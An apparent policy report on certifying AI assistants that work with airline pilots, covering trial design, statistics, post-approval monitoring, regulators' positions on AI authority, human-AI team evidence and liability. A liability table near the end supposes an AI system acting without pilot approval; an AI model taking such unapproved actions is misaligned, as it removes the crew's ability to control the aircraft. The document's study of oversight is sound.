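| Adaptation | The controller calls while the pilot is handing over the radio | Proxima confirms that it has the radio but does not transmit | "Take it", without naming a task | Pilot and system log agree on who has the radio in 95% of runs; someone answers within 10 seconds in 95% |

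Pilots will not make the required mistake on demand, so experimenters can test Proxima's response with a pilot who follows a script and always proposes continuing the approach. They also need pilots without a script, who may or may not make the mistake, to find out what happens to the flight. A good system might not produce a wrong output in the whole trial, so the wrong outputs need to be scripted too. An experimenter can insert them, much as a person secretly did the startle detector's job in the FOCUS trial.

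Two of the tests need matching controls. A system that always told the pilot to go around would score perfectly on warnings, so some runs have 900 metres of visibility to check whether Proxima objects to a permitted landing. In the negotiation test, the tower actually reports 900 metres in half the runs, and Proxima should then withdraw its objection. This way, a system that always insists or always agrees will fail. If Proxima did not hear the tower itself, it should ask for a repeat.

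The events also need to occur together. While the autopilot is working, it hardly matters whether Proxima uses a visibility of 900 or 700 metres, since the approach is permitted with either. Once the autopilot fails, the difference determines whether the landing is permitted. If Proxima missed the visibility update, it will approve the landing because its calculation is correct but uses the wrong number. Separate tests show which function failed, but the authority needs a combined scenario to see whether the team recovers.

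For the 95% thresholds, the applicant needs 59 clean runs with 59 different pilots, or 93 runs with one failure allowed. The 99% threshold for warnings needs 299 clean runs. Proxima's part of that requirement can be tested without surprising the pilots, so scripted pilots can supply thousands of runs with different speeds, winds and phrasings. The applicant can then save its unscripted pilots for the combined scenario.

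### Proxima, a second pilot, or nobody

The comparison group determines what the trial can show. Comparing a pilot who uses Proxima with a pilot flying alone shows whether Proxima helps a single pilot. Comparing a pilot who uses Proxima with a two-pilot crew shows whether it could replace the second pilot in this scenario. The maker of a system that assists two-pilot crews would need to compare those crews with and without it.

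Success should mean the same thing in every group. Here it could mean that the pilot abandons the approach before the 1,000-foot limit, keeps speed and altitude within set margins and leaves no call unanswered. Suppose the trial produced these invented results:

| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 80% |
| Pilot with Proxima giving correct output | 95% |
| Pilot with Proxima giving wrong output | 50% |
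| Two-pilot crew | 93% |

If Proxima is right in a share a of real emergencies, the team's success rate is:

0.95 × a + 0.50 × (1 − a)

Proxima has to be right in at least 67% of emergencies to do better than the pilot alone, and in about 96% to match the two-pilot crew. At 90%, the team succeeds 90.5% of the time, so Proxima would make single-pilot flight safer but would still be worse than a second pilot. It would match the second pilot at 90% if pilots coped better with its wrong output, succeeding in 75% of those cases instead of 50%.

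Showing that Proxima equals a second pilot also takes a much larger trial than showing that it helps a lone pilot. Suppose the Proxima team's true success rate is 93%. With a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a trial needs about 83 pilots per group to show an improvement over 80%. To show that the team is no more than three percentage points worse than a two-pilot crew with the same 93% success rate, it needs about 900 runs per group. Each run should use new participants, so the trial would need about 2,700 pilots. A five-point margin would reduce this to around 970, but it would also allow a system that fails in up to 12% of runs, compared with 7% for two-pilot crews.

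A single scenario would not answer the question even with that many pilots. The second pilot can also take over if the first one collapses, smell smoke or deal with a passenger, and a trial about autopilots measures none of this. Dubois reports in *Pilot Union Praises EASA’s Warier Approach To Single-Pilot Operations* that EASA has become more cautious about single-pilot operations since releasing its research on them. An applicant that only wants to support existing crews has a far easier case to prove, and should not describe its product as a replacement for anyone.

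### Monitoring after approval

Some of the numbers used to approve a system will be estimates, which can be checked against data once the system is in service. Under SA-02, EASA wants the applicant to identify the data that a continuous safety assessment needs. Under SA-03, the applicant defines target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that its design assumptions hold. EXP-09 requires a way to record and retrieve the data that explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user.

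Suppose the applicant predicted one needless objection per 1,000 flights, and the fleet makes 10,000 flights a month. The applicant should expect about ten needless objections a month, with some variation by chance. If it investigates whenever there are 18 or more in a month, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 1.4% of months. If the true rate doubles, this rule will trigger an investigation within one month about 70% of the time and within two months about 91%. For a rarer and more dangerous error, such as a wrong diagnosis that the pilot follows, one case should be enough to start an investigation.

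Besides counting pilots' corrections, the applicant should have experts review a random sample of flights, including flights where nothing seemed to go wrong. Corrections could fall because the system has improved or because pilots have stopped checking it. The experts can tell which by counting the wrong outputs that pilots accepted.

EASA suggests that authorities also ask how the organisation will detect data drift, misuse, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour. Data drift means conditions in service have moved away from those in the training data. At Frankfurt, even a new approach procedure or a change in how controllers phrase visibility reports could cause it. Proxima's error rate could then rise even though its software had not changed since approval.

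The applicant should decide in advance what happens when a monitored value crosses its limit. It could switch off one function, such as negotiation, and leave the rest in use, if it has tested that combination and pilots have trained for it. Monitoring also has to cover the assumptions about the aircraft. The 10% allowance calculated earlier assumed one autopilot disconnection per 10,000 flight hours. If service data showed three, the allowance would fall to 3.3%, and a team that had passed with a 5% failure rate would no longer pass, even though neither the pilots nor Proxima had become worse.

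## Whether AI should be approved as a teammate or only as a tool

Testing a system like Proxima makes sense only if authorities are willing to approve AI that argues with pilots and takes over some of their tasks. EASA, the FAA and Europe's pilots disagree about whether to call AI a teammate, whether it may hold any authority, and whether rules should prescribe its capabilities or only the level of safety it must meet.

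| | EASA | FAA | European Cockpit Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "teammate" | Writes of "human-AI teaming", but tries to keep "situation awareness" for people | Treats AI as a computer and rejects human-centred language | Accepts AI as a support tool |
| Authority | Partial at Level 2B, under the user's supervision | Possible over specific functions, with the designer accountable | None in safety-critical work, even limited |
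| Rules | Lists capabilities as design objectives | Relies on existing performance-based rules | Wants the same standards as for other systems, plus limits on how AI gives advice |

The FAA objects most strongly to the word "teammate" but allows AI some authority, while the pilots object mainly to giving AI authority.

### The word "teammate"

The FAA released its first AI roadmap on 24 July 2024, according to The Air Current. One of the seven principles in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is "Avoid personification". The FAA argues that when automation takes over a person's task, responsibility for that task moves to the system's designer, and that treating the machine as a colleague makes this less clear.

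The FAA also warns that AI fails differently from people. Pilots have some idea of how a tired colleague makes mistakes, but an AI system might discuss the weather sensibly for an hour and then get a question wrong that any student pilot could answer. The FAA therefore writes that AI cannot be a copilot or part of crew resource management, and that pilots must not see it as another human "with whom they can reason or negotiate". It also avoids writing about trust in AI. The FAA planned to update the roadmap periodically, but Version I appears to be the only version so far.

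The best argument for EASA's language is that it draws attention to work that designers of ordinary tools can skip. For example, designers of a system that hands radio communication back to the pilot have to consider whether the pilot is ready to take over. In a 2004 paper, Klein and colleagues listed ten challenges in making automation a "team player", including making it predictable and easy to direct. These are engineering requirements that a machine can meet without being anything like a person.

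An older experiment suggests that both sides are partly right. In 1996, Nass, Fogg and Moon had 56 people work on a problem with a computer. Participants who were told that their evaluation depended on the computer's performance as well as their own thought its information was better and conformed to it more. Being told this had a larger effect than sharing a team name with the computer.

This supports the FAA's concern that people defer too much to a machine partner. But it also suggests that banning the word "teammate" would not solve the problem, because a pilot and a Level 2B system depend on each other. Authorities should test how often pilots accept wrong advice, whatever the manufacturer calls the product.

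Part of the dispute is only about vocabulary. If a pilot reports a dry runway and the system recalculates the landing distance, EASA can call this negotiation and the FAA can call it input and output. The FAA's principle would matter more for a system with a human name that announced "I'm worried about this approach". Giving the landing distance would be clearer and safer.

Manufacturers that want approval in both the US and Europe would benefit if the FAA and EASA took a common position. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that leaders of the two agencies will regularly review their work on certification and flight-deck automation.

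### Whether AI may hold partial authority

In their December 2025 joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, ask that AI give pilots options, "never a fixed outcome". They also want it to show how it selected the options and how confident it is in them. The pilot would choose an option, or none, and start any action.

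The strongest argument for this position is that if pilots remain answerable for the flight, they need enough authority to prevent an accident. The associations add that people can improvise in situations that nobody foresaw, while an AI system may stop giving answers or invent them. ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport, an independent decision-maker. The argument about authority holds regardless of who makes it, though pilots' unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers have in selling automation.

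The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of what pilots fear. Its MCAS software, which was conventional and not AI, could push the nose down based on a single sensor. The pilots had switches that could disable it, but two crews failed to regain control, and 346 people died. Providing an override may not be enough for a surprised crew with several alarms sounding.

The strongest argument against the pilots' position is that some decisions leave no time to choose between options. Collision avoidance systems command one manoeuvre, and pilots have to follow it. The FAA notes that the newest standard for these systems, ACAS X, uses risk models developed through machine learning. The rule against fixed outcomes, if read literally, would exclude such a system, even though the pilot still flies the aircraft.

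Automation can also save people who cannot act. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a conventional system that takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The system has a great deal of authority for a few seconds but doesn't discuss anything with the pilot, whereas HAIKU's diversion assistant discusses airports with the crew but leaves the decision to them. A regulator can therefore approve a system's authority to act without approving discussion with the crew, or the reverse.

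The pilots' position leaves some room for this. ECA and IFALPA want AI to have authority "commensurate with that of any normal aircraft system", and a normal autopilot controls the aircraft for most of a flight. ECA told Halldale that it objected to even limited operational authority for AI "at the current level of technological maturity", but also that humans must always remain the sole decision-makers.

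A reasonable compromise would be to grant authority separately for each function. The applicant would have to show that waiting for the pilot is more dangerous than acting, that the system recognises the situation reliably, and that a surprised pilot can stop it. Preventing a collision with the ground could meet this test, but choosing a diversion airport in cruise would fail it while the pilot is conscious, because the crew has minutes to decide.

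In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong similarly argues that for air taxis, certifying the machine is not enough, and that aviation also has to define the authority under which it operates.

### Whether people and AI perform better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of the evidence, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary) worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 better than people alone. Combinations tended to lose performance on decisions, which are most of what an AI partner in a cockpit would help with. They also lost performance when the AI alone was better than people alone, and gained when people were better.

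A simple calculation shows how a team can beat the person and still lose to the machine. Suppose a pilot chooses correctly between two options 80% of the time and an AI system 95% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 76% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. They disagree in the other 23%, and the pilot has to decide who is right. If the pilot picks the right side in a share s of the disagreements, the team's success rate is:

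0.76 + 0.23 × s

| Share of disagreements the pilot resolves correctly | Team's success rate |
|---|---|
| 17% | 80%, the same as the pilot alone |
| 70% | 92% |
| 83% | 95%, the same as the AI alone |
| 95% | 98% |

The AI is right in 83% of the disagreements, so the pilot improves on the AI alone only by resolving more than 83% of them correctly. This becomes harder as AI improves. The pilot needs a way to recognise the AI's mistakes, such as an independent instrument or a view out of the window.

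Newer studies fit this pattern. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could use it missed most of its potential benefit.

Clinicians benefited more when the AI compared its assessment with theirs. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), 70 clinicians and an AI system assessed cases separately, and the system then pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

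This is encouraging for EASA's idea of having the pilot and the system work separately before comparing solutions, but it gives less reason to think that the pair will outperform a good AI system. The clinicians were also working from written cases, whereas a pilot would have to fly the aircraft at the same time.

In another 2025 experiment, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. This is not good evidence for replacing a second pilot, because one bad decision can crash an aircraft, whereas a weak product idea does no harm if a better one is available.

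For certification, comparing a human-AI team with today's crews is more important than comparing it with AI alone. An AI system that beats pilots on a set of diagnoses still cannot do the rest of their job, so the authority usually could not approve it to work alone. A team that is safer than the present crew would be an improvement even if its pilots sometimes overruled correct advice from the AI. The comparison with AI alone matters for narrow functions that a machine could perform by itself, where better performance by the AI alone is a reason to give it authority.

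### What a second pilot contributes

EASA's research on smaller crews gives a more specific idea of what an AI partner would have to do. The main proposal would let one pilot fly a long-haul airliner during cruise while the other sleeps. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed this proposal using interviews, a large pilot survey, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, and concluded that nobody can currently show it to be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

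One reason is that a lone pilot has no second pilot to cross-check decisions. In one scenario, the lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, which was corrected only after the second pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. Rutten and colleagues expect that an aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but they found no technology or procedure that replaces the second pilot's cross-check.

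A second pilot also notices when the first becomes ill. In an older simulation that the researchers cite, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. No single instrument could detect every form of such incapacitation. A colleague can notice sweating or odd inputs and ask a question, while a system that monitors only the controls may have nothing to detect during quiet cruise flight.

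The sleeping pilot is not a quick backup either, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. Crews did handle an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, but the pilot who had rested was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

The study compared one pilot with two and did not test one pilot with an AI partner. Manufacturers also did not give the researchers details of the support systems they were planning. The study therefore cannot show that AI would fail in this role. But applicants now have a list of functions to replace if they want to remove a pilot, and most of these are close to what EASA expects of a Level 2B system. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead with single-pilot operations.

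Some of what the second pilot contributes may be hard to specify. In *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets*, published in Communications of the ACM, computer scientists and human factors experts warn that replacing one pilot with AI would ignore subtle psychological roles that two pilots play for each other. This is a strong reason to begin with AI that supports two pilots, so the crew keeps those roles while the authority learns how well the system works.

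### Whether arguing is safer than alerting

An alert directs the pilot's attention to a problem, while a system that argues also recommends a solution and defends it. This could help the pilot respond faster and better, but a persuasive wrong recommendation could do more damage than a wrong alert.

Sarter and Schroeder tested part of this in 2001 with 27 pilots who faced icing in a simulator. One display showed where ice had formed, and another showed commands for responding to it. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no display, and their performance fell further with the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that displays of the aircraft's condition may be preferable to command displays in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

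A 2014 analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues also found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A system that argues for a plan is already selecting actions, even if the pilot still carries them out.

But neither study tested a system that gives reasons and responds to objections. Talking with such a system might help pilots discover that its advice is wrong, but it might also make them more confident in that advice, as explanations did in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

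Alerts can also fail. On Air France 447, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. An alert that cannot take new information keeps warning about a wet runway after the tower has reported it dry. Letting the pilot correct the system is useful even if the system never tries to persuade anyone.

The right choice depends on how often the system is correct. Here are invented success rates for pilots using two versions of the same system:

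| Version | System is right | System is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 90% | 78% |
| Alert, recommendation and argument | 96% | 60% |

If the system is right in a share a of cases, the two versions are equally safe when:

0.90 × a + 0.78 × (1 − a) = 0.96 × a + 0.60 × (1 − a)

This gives a = 0.75. If the system is right 90% of the time, pilots succeed in 92.4% of cases with the version that argues and 88.8% with alerts only. If it is right 60% of the time, they succeed in 81.6% of cases with the version that argues and 85.2% with alerts only.

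The claim that arguing is less safe is therefore plausible for unfamiliar emergencies, where the system is more likely to be wrong and the pilot has little time to check. The claim is weaker for a diversion with 12 minutes to spare. A designer could have the system argue only in situations where its tested accuracy is well above the break-even point, and give a plain alert elsewhere.

### Prescribing capabilities or safety outcomes

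The FAA prefers to use its existing rules, which require that a system perform its intended function and that its failures not create an unacceptable hazard. It expects these rules to be adequate for AI that does not learn in service. It would treat problems between pilots and automation as ordinary human factors problems unless AI adds a new risk. The details go into issue papers for each project. Companies can gain experience with functions whose failure has only minor effects.

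This approach lets the applicant choose the simplest design that works. EASA's 2024 objectives leave less freedom. A system that only exchanged tasks with the pilot in real time would be Level 2B, so it would also have to meet HF-05 and HF-08, which call for the system to be able to argue. Adding a negotiation function just to meet these objectives could make the system more complicated and less safe.

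The best argument for requiring specific capabilities is that fatal accidents are too rare for any trial to show that an AI partner prevents them. A system that cannot recognise when a crew is shutting down the wrong engine might also do well in an ordinary simulator trial because no crew happened to make that mistake, whereas if the capability were required, someone would have to test it. The FAA's approach has a related gap, since the agency concedes that existing software guidance is inadequate for learned systems.

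EASA could keep its list but require each capability only if the applicant's safety case depends on it. A manufacturer that claims its system will catch wrong engine shutdowns would have to prove it, but could leave out negotiation if its safety case doesn't rely on it. It is unclear whether NPA 2025-07 takes this approach. The training company CAE described the NPA's requirements to Halldale as high-level and independent of technology, but 120magl's summary still includes shared awareness and dynamic task allocation.

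The pilots' associations ask that AI be held to the same standard as other systems, but they also prescribe features. A rule requiring AI to always present several options would work poorly if only one runway were within reach.

### What aviation professionals accept

EASA asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI and published the results in September 2025. Average acceptance was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the uses.

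The second figure may suggest more opposition than there is. The 67% of respondents who rejected at least one of the eight scenarios may have rejected only one each, in which case the average scenario was rejected by about 8% of all respondents, or they may have rejected as many as all eight, which would raise that average to 67%. A regulator would need the results for each scenario to know whether professionals object to AI in general or to particular uses, such as giving it authority.

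Acceptance is also weak evidence of safety, since people can like a dangerous system. The survey is more useful for identifying professionals' concerns. The main ones included the limits of AI's performance and accountability, and a strong majority wanted robust regulation and supervision. EASA has also been preparing a survey of the public, according to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026). It will ask whether people accept AI that makes recommendations or decisions, and whether operators must be able to intervene at any time.

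### Who is responsible after a disagreement

The AI system cannot be responsible. The FAA holds its designer and maintainer accountable for how it performs, unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else. The pilot in command remains responsible for the flight. EASA lists responsibility in advanced automation as a question authorities should ask, but does not answer it.

These responsibilities can overlap, so following the system's advice does not automatically excuse the pilot, and rejecting it does not automatically excuse the maker. Investigators and courts would have to look at what each could reasonably have done:

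| What happened | Question about the pilot | Question about the maker |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot followed wrong advice | Could a competent pilot have noticed in the time available? | Why was the advice wrong, and did the tests cover this situation? |
| The pilot rejected correct advice | What did the pilot know, and why did they reject it? | Was the advice clear and early enough, or had false alarms taught pilots to ignore it? |
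| The system dropped a correct objection after a mistaken reply | Was the reply reasonable? | Why did the system accept it? |
| The system acted without approval | Did the pilot have a real chance to stop it? | Was the action within the approved design? |

Injured passengers usually don't have to settle these questions before claiming compensation. Under the 1999 Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, the airline is liable for proven damages up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a little over $200,000) per passenger, even if it was not at fault. Above that amount, it can avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent or that only a third party was. The airline can then try to recover its costs from the manufacturer.

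The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also helped cause the injury. The maker of a defective AI partner therefore could not defeat a passenger's claim just by arguing that the pilot should have rejected the AI's advice.

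Criminal responsibility can extend beyond the people at the controls. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the company responsible for the Zurich control centre, over the Überlingen collision. An airline that trained its pilots poorly in using an AI partner, or ignored reports that the AI gave wrong advice, could also share the blame.

Legal rules may influence what pilots do in flight. ECA and IFALPA warn that unclear liability could lead people to protect themselves instead of choosing the best outcome. If a pilot thinks there is a 60% chance that the system's advice is wrong, and following wrong advice would be as dangerous as rejecting correct advice, the safer choice is to reject it. But if the airline punishes pilots only for rejecting advice that turns out to be right, following it is safer for the pilot's career, which would give the system a kind of authority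 that nobody had approved.

The EU law on reporting aviation incidents, Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, offers a better standard. It protects staff from punishment for decisions consistent with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence. Airlines should apply this standard equally to pilots who follow the system's advice and pilots who reject it, judging both by what they knew at the time.

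Doing that requires a record of what the system displayed, what the pilot replied and what each did next. ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct what an operator saw, but also want to keep pilots' data out of disciplinary proceedings. Both are possible if accident investigators and safety analysts can use the record but the pilot's managers cannot.
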